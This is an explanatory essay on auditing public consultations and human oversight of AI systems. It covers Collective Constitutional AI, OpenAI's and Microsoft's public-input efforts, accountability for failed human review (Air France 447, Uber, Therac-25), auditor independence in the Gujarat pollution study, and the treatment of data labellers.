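A decision can look more popular than it is when its supporters are more likely to participate. Suppose the site's users are evenly split on automated removals, but 6% of supporters answer a survey and only 2% of opponents do. The survey will show 75% support, even if nobody meant to skew it. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the research teams it funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models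 behave.

### Following one proposal

An auditor can test a consultation by following a single contribution from start to finish. Suppose the site invites users to help revise its harassment rules. Two hundred people take part and submit 60 proposals, and the site adopts three. Proposal 17 would stop the site from removing posts in which people quote an insult they received.

| Question | What the auditor checks for Proposal 17 |
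|---|---|
| Who was invited, and who came? | The invitation list, the response rates, and whether the 200 included people who had lost posts for quoting insults |
| What could they decide? | Which rules were open to change, and what the invitation promised |
| How did the site combine their views? | Who merged and reworded proposals, and whether the point about quotation survived |
| What changed? | The rule, the labellers' instructions, the model, and the posts it removes |
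| Who could refuse the result? | Whether anyone outside the site could block the final text |
| Did participants learn why? | What the site told the person who wrote the proposal, and when |

A site can adopt a proposal without changing its decisions. If it amends the published rule but not the labellers' instructions or the model, it will keep removing quoted insults. The auditor can check for this by running the same 1,000 posts through the old and new systems and counting how many get a different decision.

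The site's headline figure, three adopted proposals out of 60, fits two very different consultations.

| | Consultation A | Consultation B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals adopted | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Proposals that asked for one of the three changes | 3 | 41 |
| Changes the site had already planned | 3 | 0 |
| Posts decided differently, out of 1,000 | 2 | 90 |
| Other proposals that received a reason | 0 of 57 | 19 of 19 |

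In Consultation B, 41 people asked for the same three changes, and the site adopted the clearest version of each. In Consultation A, the site would have made all three changes anyway. A higher adoption count isn't necessarily better, since the site could accept 50 spelling corrections. It also can't accept every proposal if 20 are for stricter rules and 20 are for looser ones.

The hardest part for an auditor is establishing what the site would have done without the consultation. This requires either dated drafts from before the consultation opened or a copy of the site's planned text, given to the auditor in advance.

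Both consultations are on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, because the site kept the final decision. The ladder ranks participation by how much power participants have, not by how much they change. A powerful user council might change nothing because it agrees with the site. An auditor should therefore report both how much power participants had and what changed because of them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

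In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, a training technique in which a model critiques and compares answers according to a written list of principles (the constitution).

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to audit most of it. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a chatbot's behaviour can also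 affect the 42% who hadn't.

Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and contributed 1,127 of their own, of which 275 passed moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." Rejecting such requests was reasonable, but it shows that participants could decide less than some of them thought.

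To choose among the rest, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. Like Community Notes, this method favours statements that appeal to both sides. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. A statement with 95% support in the first group and 60% in the second has 83% support overall but scores only 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. Only the second statement would have passed the effective cut-off of 0.723.

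The researchers, not the participants, chose the cut-off. They kept the top 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95, and they thought a list of similar length would be safer for training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula protects a minority that is large and distinct enough to form its own group, but does little for one scattered across groups. A statement still scores 0.90 if 5% of each group object strongly to it and everyone else supports it.

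About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. To measure the effect, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
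| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower across the political spectrum | 2–3 points higher |

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harm, the models differed by a barely significant 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

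The public's model matched the public's political opinions less well than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which is consistent with the public's request for impartiality. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These results show that the public's constitution changed the model, but they don't show that it followed each principle. Huang, Liao and colleagues did not test this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far such models follow specific principles.

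The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. About half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, so there were fewer to add than the length of the public's list suggests. As with the site's three proposals, an auditor would have to ask what happened to the other ideas and what difference the one principle made.

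Participants had no power to refuse the result. In *Governing AI through character*, Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues (2026) conclude that the experiment changed the inputs to the constitution but not who had authority over it. They also note that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 doesn't present the experiment as a source of its authority. The researchers who ran the experiment published the anonymised votes and the code, so an outsider can at least rerun the selection with a different rule.

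### OpenAI's democratic inputs programme

OpenAI's nonprofit arm began by offering ten $100,000 grants in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The grants were for experiments in a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

The winning teams tried methods such as video discussions and votes that recorded how strongly people felt. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had more than 72% support among Democrats, among Republicans and among independents. In every session, though, a small group felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company that consults people once may be acting on views they no longer hold.

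In January 2024, OpenAI promised to create a "Collective Alignment" team, build a system for feeding public input into its models, and run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

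People agreed with the Spec about 80% of the time, but they didn't read the Spec itself. OpenAI chose the prompts and used one of its own models to rank the answers based on the model's interpretation of the Spec. That model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced this interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's training rather than the Spec.

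Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred some, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was least likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. The reviewers also considered risks that the survey couldn't measure, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier.

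So public input did change the Spec, just over two years after the first grants. It is less clear that the grants contributed, because the survey used a new procedure rather than one of the ten prototypes. An auditor would have to ask OpenAI what it took from the prototypes. Participants had no veto, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with them, so they had no chance to correct a researcher who misread their explanations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the ways the company gathers public feedback.

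### Microsoft's consultation in 2026

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models and gave the public six weeks to comment. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company hadn't yet trained any models on the code. It planned to publish a revised version later that year and use it to guide development from 2027. The timing is a good sign because comments could still affect the training.

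Some important choices came before the consultation, when Microsoft drafted the code after talking to academics and business leaders and holding focus groups with members of the public. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft used the consultation to ask for help with difficult points, including how to define "human flourishing" and where the language was too loose to evaluate. Those questions are about improving the code, so someone who thinks Microsoft shouldn't be writing it alone would have to raise that unprompted.

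Open consultations also attract whoever has the time and interest to respond, so an auditor would need to know how many responses came from companies, campaigners and ordinary users.

Microsoft plans to publish what it learned, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. To trace a contribution, an auditor would need the individual comments, the September draft, the revised code and Microsoft's reasons for each change, not just a summary of themes. Tests of the models Microsoft trains in 2027 could then show whether the new wording affected their behaviour.

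### What consultation without power is worth

The main defence of these exercises is that developers can learn from people without sharing power with them. There is decent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI both did this. Anthropic's own constitution had no specific focus on accessibility until Americans asked for it, and the model trained on their principles showed a comparatively large fall in disability bias. OpenAI found that its Spec differed from public opinion mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

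There are also reasons not to make a survey binding. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to individual prompts without weighing one principle against another. A company that rejects a popular proposal because it would endanger children may be right. But these are also reasons to give participants more time and information, and they don't establish that the company should make the final decision.

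One objection is that consultation makes a company's decisions look more legitimate than they are. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. A survey of 1,000 people doesn't change that if the same executives decide which answers to use. The objection resembles Ben Green's worry that a human reviewer can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable.

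Some of the defenders' arguments add to the concern. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that listening to the public would align AI with society's expectations, ease people's anxiety and boost adoption. If a consultation eases anxiety without changing anything, people may end up trusting a system more than they should. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who joined a discussion became more confident that the public could help guide AI, while OpenAI was still planning how to use such input. This is only indirect evidence for the objection, because participants gained confidence in the public rather than in OpenAI.

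Companies don't always claim much authority for these exercises. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on Claude's 2026 constitution, including a judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic has been open that the document doesn't come "from the governed" (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026).

On this evidence, the defence justifies running limited consultations but not calling them democratic. A company can fairly say that it asked 1,000 people and changed some of its rules as a result. If it says that the public decides how its models behave, an auditor should ask who outside the company could have refused the result. No participant in the three cases here could have refused it.

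Some proposals would give people that power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies that ignored the council's choices would lose access to federal contracts. This would be close to delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, at least for the models the government buys. The council would still depend on others for much of what it knew. Experts from government and industry would prepare its three-month training, and members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to submit a constitution.

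In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make it harder for companies or governments to choose agreeable members or control what they hear, but it would also leave the assembly with no obvious way to make a company comply with its decisions.

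## Who is accountable when human review fails

Consulting people about a system's rules doesn't make anyone accountable for its mistakes. Suppose a user of the moderation site posts a threat they received and asks for help. The model flags the post as harassment, and a reviewer approves its removal. Somebody owes the user an explanation, but it isn't obvious who should give it.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a site publishes monthly removal figures but nobody can question it about them, it is transparent but not accountable. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation, which takes place before a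 decision rather than after it.

A reviewer can be accountable without being to blame, because the explanation they owe may clear them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if they had enough control over the action and knew enough about what they were doing and what might follow. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John controlled his hand, but he didn't know what the button did.

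Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. If John had thrown away the instructions unread, he might be to blame for not knowing what they said. The same is true of a reviewer who skipped the training on quoted threats, or a manager who sets a quota without finding out how long a review takes. It is not true of a reviewer whose screen left out the surrounding replies.

Some philosophers argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to a choice the person knew was wrong. On that view, a manager who never thought about how long reviews take would often escape blame. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame by not thinking. An organisation can avoid much of this dispute by stating in writing who must time reviews before setting a quota, because a manager who has read that rule can't claim to be unaware of the duty.

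### The moral crumple zone

After an accident involving an automated system, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology's reputation instead, by taking the blame for something they barely controlled.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed while flying from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped protecting the plane against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air too steeply. The remedy is to point the nose down, but one pilot pulled it up. The wings' angle to the air became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning.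 Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators described several causes, including the feedback from the system and the crew's training, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots had failed.

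These pilots had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests. Elish accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to recover. But they lacked clear information, and two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes. It seems fair to partly blame them, as long as the investigation also looks at other causes.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display showed that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already assigned fault, and that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction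 except patients' reports of pain.

On the moderation site, the log could create a crumple zone. The entry for a removal lists Reviewer 14, but not the people who set the quota, chose the 0.8 threshold or decided what the screen would show. An auditor should ask the site to record those decisions too, with a date and a name for each. Otherwise, an investigation that starts from the log will find only the reviewer to question. TechDispatch, citing Elish, warns that adding a human shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

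### How much the person could change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much a person's input can affect the computation. It uses the idea of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer; here, the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an output. The route-planning examples are from the paper.

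| Arrangement | Real questions | Planning a route | Moderating a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None. The person can only let the system finish or stop it | Take the one route on offer, or ignore it | Approve the removal or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer becomes the output | Choose from several routes | Choose between removal, a warning label and a temporary suspension |
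| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Answer questions about the trip, after which the planner may suggest a train | Supply missing context, see a revised assessment, and continue |

The word "trivial" can mislead. A reviewer who can only block removals still decides whether a flagged post stays up, and Baum and Laux would call that reviewer a gate. The number of questions isn't a reliable measure of influence either, since Chiodo and colleagues note that a system could collect someone's judgement and then not use it. Formal equivalence is also weak evidence of whether a person can cope with the task. Answering 20 fixed yes-or-no questions is equivalent to picking one option from a list of 2²⁰, or about a million, but nobody could use a list that long.

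Their example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the operator to do. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, then spent about four seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about how long a person takes to react. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Elish adds that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

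According to Chiodo and colleagues, Uber's operator bore all the criminal liability. Watching a phone would be a serious lapse, and an attentive operator might have seen the pedestrian without a warning. But Uber had designed a job that required constant attention and gave the operator almost nothing to do.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where possible, because it gives people more chances to notice and correct problems. They argue that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. The person's answers change what the system does next, and the system's questions affect how the person thinks about the case, so their contributions are hard to separate.

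Their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable seems too strong, because it equates predicting what a system will do with explaining what it did. With a complete log, an investigator can explain a result that nobody could have predicted. An oracle machine is deterministic apart from the answers it receives, so the investigator could replay a session, change one of the person's answers and see whether the output changes. It is harder to work out what the person would have said if the system had asked something else, and that can't be determined from any log.

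Whatever the arrangement, Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the reviewer solely liable, except perhaps for malice or serious negligence. Even then, they hold designers responsible for building in controls against such behaviour. When nobody can isolate the cause, they suggest looking at British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed asbestos at several workplaces, and no test could identify which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure would pay 30% of the damages.

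Later that year, Parliament reversed the rule of proportional liability for mesothelioma, which let victims claim the full amount from any one liable employer. If each company behind an AI system owed only its own share, a user who couldn't trace or sue the model's provider would lose the provider's share of the compensation.

### One wrongful removal, two workloads

Suppose the site buys its model from an outside provider. The replies on the reviewer's screen clearly showed that the user was quoting a threat, but the reviewer approved the removal after six seconds. The site has timed unhurried reviews at about 30 seconds.

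A reviewer who checks 400 posts in an eight-hour day has more than enough time for each, but one who checks 2,400 has an average of 12 seconds per post and has to rush most of them.

| | 400 posts a day | 2,400 posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Most of the blame, because the reviewer had the time, the evidence and the training | Little blame, though the reviewer should still explain what happened |
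| Manager | Some, if the log was full of six-second approvals and the manager ignored them | A lot, if the manager set the quota or knew it was impossible and didn't object |
| Deployer (the site) | Some, if it never tested whether reviewers catch errors | Most, because it decided how many reviewers to employ and relied on reviews that it had good reason to doubt |
| Model provider | Some, if it knew that the model misreads quoted threats and didn't say so | The same, or more if it advertised that one person could review 2,400 posts a day |

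Under either workload, the site owes the user an explanation and must restore the post, because it chose the model and the reviewers and the user has no relationship with anyone else in the table. The site can then seek a contribution from the provider.

Small changes in the facts would change how blame is divided. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish a model's provider from the integrator, who builds the prompts and interface around it. If an integrator had designed a screen that hid the replies, much of the blame would shift to the integrator, even with 400 posts a day. If the reviewer had told the manager that the quota was impossible, and the manager had told the site's directors, the directors could not claim ignorance.

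Two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, but their shares of a compensation payment must add up to 100%. Tests with planted errors could help set those shares. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of planted quoted-threat errors at 400 posts a day and 60% at 2,400. Then about 50 of every 60 errors they miss at the faster pace, or five-sixths, are due to the workload. This is an average, so it can't establish whether a reviewer would have caught a particular error with more time. The asbestos cases had the same gap between an average and an individual case.

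### Institutionalised distrust

Auditors can fail for the same reasons as reviewers: they may lack the necessary skill, or have an incentive not to look closely. Laux, who also developed the distinction between gates and switches with Baum, proposes to guard against both through "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and independent courts, for example, protect people who turn out to have trusted the wrong official. Laux condenses Sztompka's principles of democratic rule into six for human oversight, which the moderation site could apply as follows:

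- Justification: the site gives reasons for using the model and evidence that its reviewers and auditors can do their jobs.
- Periodical mandates: auditors serve for a limited time, so they have less reason to please the site in the hope of being hired again.
- Collective decisions: several people decide serious cases, so one careless or corrupt person can't determine the result.
- Limited powers: the people who design the tests don't also rule on appeals against the results.
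- Justiciability and accountability: users and contributors can challenge a decision before someone who can reverse it.
- Transparency: the site publishes how its oversight works and how well its reviewers perform.

The principles can conflict. Rotation may remove an auditor who has just learned how the system works, so Laux suggests combining it with a minimum standard of competence. Collective decisions depend on the voting rule and the size of the group. Two reviewers can't outvote each other, and Laux argues that a group needs at least three members to gain much accuracy from combining judgements. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes.

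Laux expects the six principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against incompetence. The argument is plausible, but it rests on democratic theory and was written mainly for public institutions. The best evidence on what changes auditors' behaviour comes from factories.

### When the audited organisation pays

An outside auditor isn't necessarily independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. Most outside audits of algorithms are in the third group.

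*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much the payment arrangement matters. In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Under existing safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all of them.

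The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

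Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the reformed one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

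Outside audits therefore have the same problem if the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor, and the three-year limit in Gujarat shows that rotation alone may not be enough. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of human review. At the moderation site, a second auditor could do the equivalent of a repeat visit by planting a fresh set of errors and comparing the catch rate with the first auditor's figure.

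American lawmakers are considering similar arrangements for advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state licenses private verifiers to certify developers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers. Supporters think that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition will raise verifiers' standards. But developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient.

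The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This could work well for harms that lead to large claims, but it would do less for the user who lost a post, since few people would sue over that.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests more modest safeguards, including registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and a ban on lead auditors holding equity in the company they audit. These would remove some reasons for auditors to be lenient, but not the hope of winning next year's contract.

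AI auditors can lack independence for a different reason. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. It would then catch few errors that the system itself missed.

Every auditor needs checking. Auditors can check samples of one another's work, as in Gujarat, and users and contributors can challenge what the auditors missed.

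### What organisations owe the people they audit

Audits can also harm contributors. A labeller may lose a week's income because of a test, and has little power to contest the result. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on contact with more than 200 data workers on four continents and over 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's Outlier platform and its competitors.

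John, a contractor in Britain, did about 36 hours of paid work over three months, at a starting rate of $15 an hour. He also spent 12 hours on unpaid training, which reduced his rate to about $11. An on-screen timer records how long each task takes. Contractors who run over may continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they also exceed the overtime limit. An American teacher spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and faced losing all the pay for the task.

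A contractor in India had earned $20–30 when Outlier suspended their account for an alleged policy breach. The contractor asked why, got no proper response, and received no money.

Contractors with grievances may be more willing to talk to reporters, so these interviews can't show how common such cases are. A 2022 study cited by AlgorithmWatch found that workers in the Global South spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on a platform, and about a third of that time was unpaid. In a December 2024 lawsuit in California, a former contractor alleged that Scale AI had promised $25 an hour and paid only part of it.

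Outlier replied to the reporters but didn't answer their specific questions. The company presents the work as a flexible way to earn extra income, and some contractors do value the flexibility. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, says tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, but total earnings don't show how much work Outlier rejects or how often it corrects a mistaken rejection.

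The moderation site could treat its contributors better without giving up its tests. Before they start, it should tell them what it records, how long it keeps the data and what a bad result can lead to.

It should also collect only the data it needs to answer a stated question. Timestamps are enough to show that someone approved 50 posts in a minute, and recording every keystroke would add little. Some research questions, such as testing the rater-state hypothesis, require more intrusive data about strain at work, but the site could compare whole shifts and kinds of material instead of keeping a file on each person's mood.

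Anyone the site accuses should see the evidence, including the disputed answers and the rule they allegedly broke. A fraud score isn't enough, because such checks can flag many honest people. Sharing the evidence may reveal some test items, which the site can then retire.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the accusation and who can restore the labeller's account and pay. By Bovens's definition, a platform isn't accountable to a labeller who can send complaints but can't make anyone answer them. Labellers may find it hard to organise because remote contractors rarely meet and Outlier's contractors have to sign confidentiality agreements. An independent body or a court may be the only forum that can impose consequences on the platform.

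Finally, the site can discard a label and still pay for it. The fraud check in the earlier example flagged 80 people who had copied AI answers and 45 who hadn't. If the site owes each of them $30, withholding everyone's pay saves $3,750, but $1,350 of that belongs to honest people. Paying everyone would give the copiers $2,400. If the site can't accept that, it could hold the money for a short, fixed period while it investigates. When it finds it wrongly rejected someone's work, it should pay in full without waiting for an appeal.

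### When reviewers work to a target

A site that discovers rubber-stamping may want to require a minimum override rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a fairly good reviewer catches 12 of them but also overrides 10 correct ones. The override rate is 2.2%, and 18 errors remain, two fewer than without review.

If the site requires a 5% override rate, the reviewer needs another 28 overrides. Only eight of the 978 approved outputs are wrong, so if the reviewer picks 28 at random, nearly all of them will be correct. Overriding them raises total errors to about 46, more than twice as many as with no review. On the dashboard, the reviewer appears more willing to challenge the model.

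This is a calculation, and there seems to be no direct study of override targets, but the factories in Gujarat are a similar case. Under the old system, auditors reported an unusual number of readings just below the legal limit, which made the plants look compliant without attracting attention. An auditor of the moderation site could look for a similar pattern, such as many reviewers with override rates just above 5%, or a burst of overrides on the last day of the month. Reviewers might also override cases where nobody is likely to complain, so the auditor should recheck a sample of the overrides.

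Other targets have their own loopholes. A manager who must keep successful appeals below 1% can improve the review or make it harder to appeal. A speed target rewards approving posts unread if approval takes fewer clicks than an override.

Rewards aren't always harmful, though. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year further improved their reports, although they didn't test these payments separately. The site could base a small bonus on how well reviewers handle a hidden mix of planted errors and correct outputs. Random overrides wouldn't help a reviewer earn it, because they would raise the false override rate along with the catch rate.
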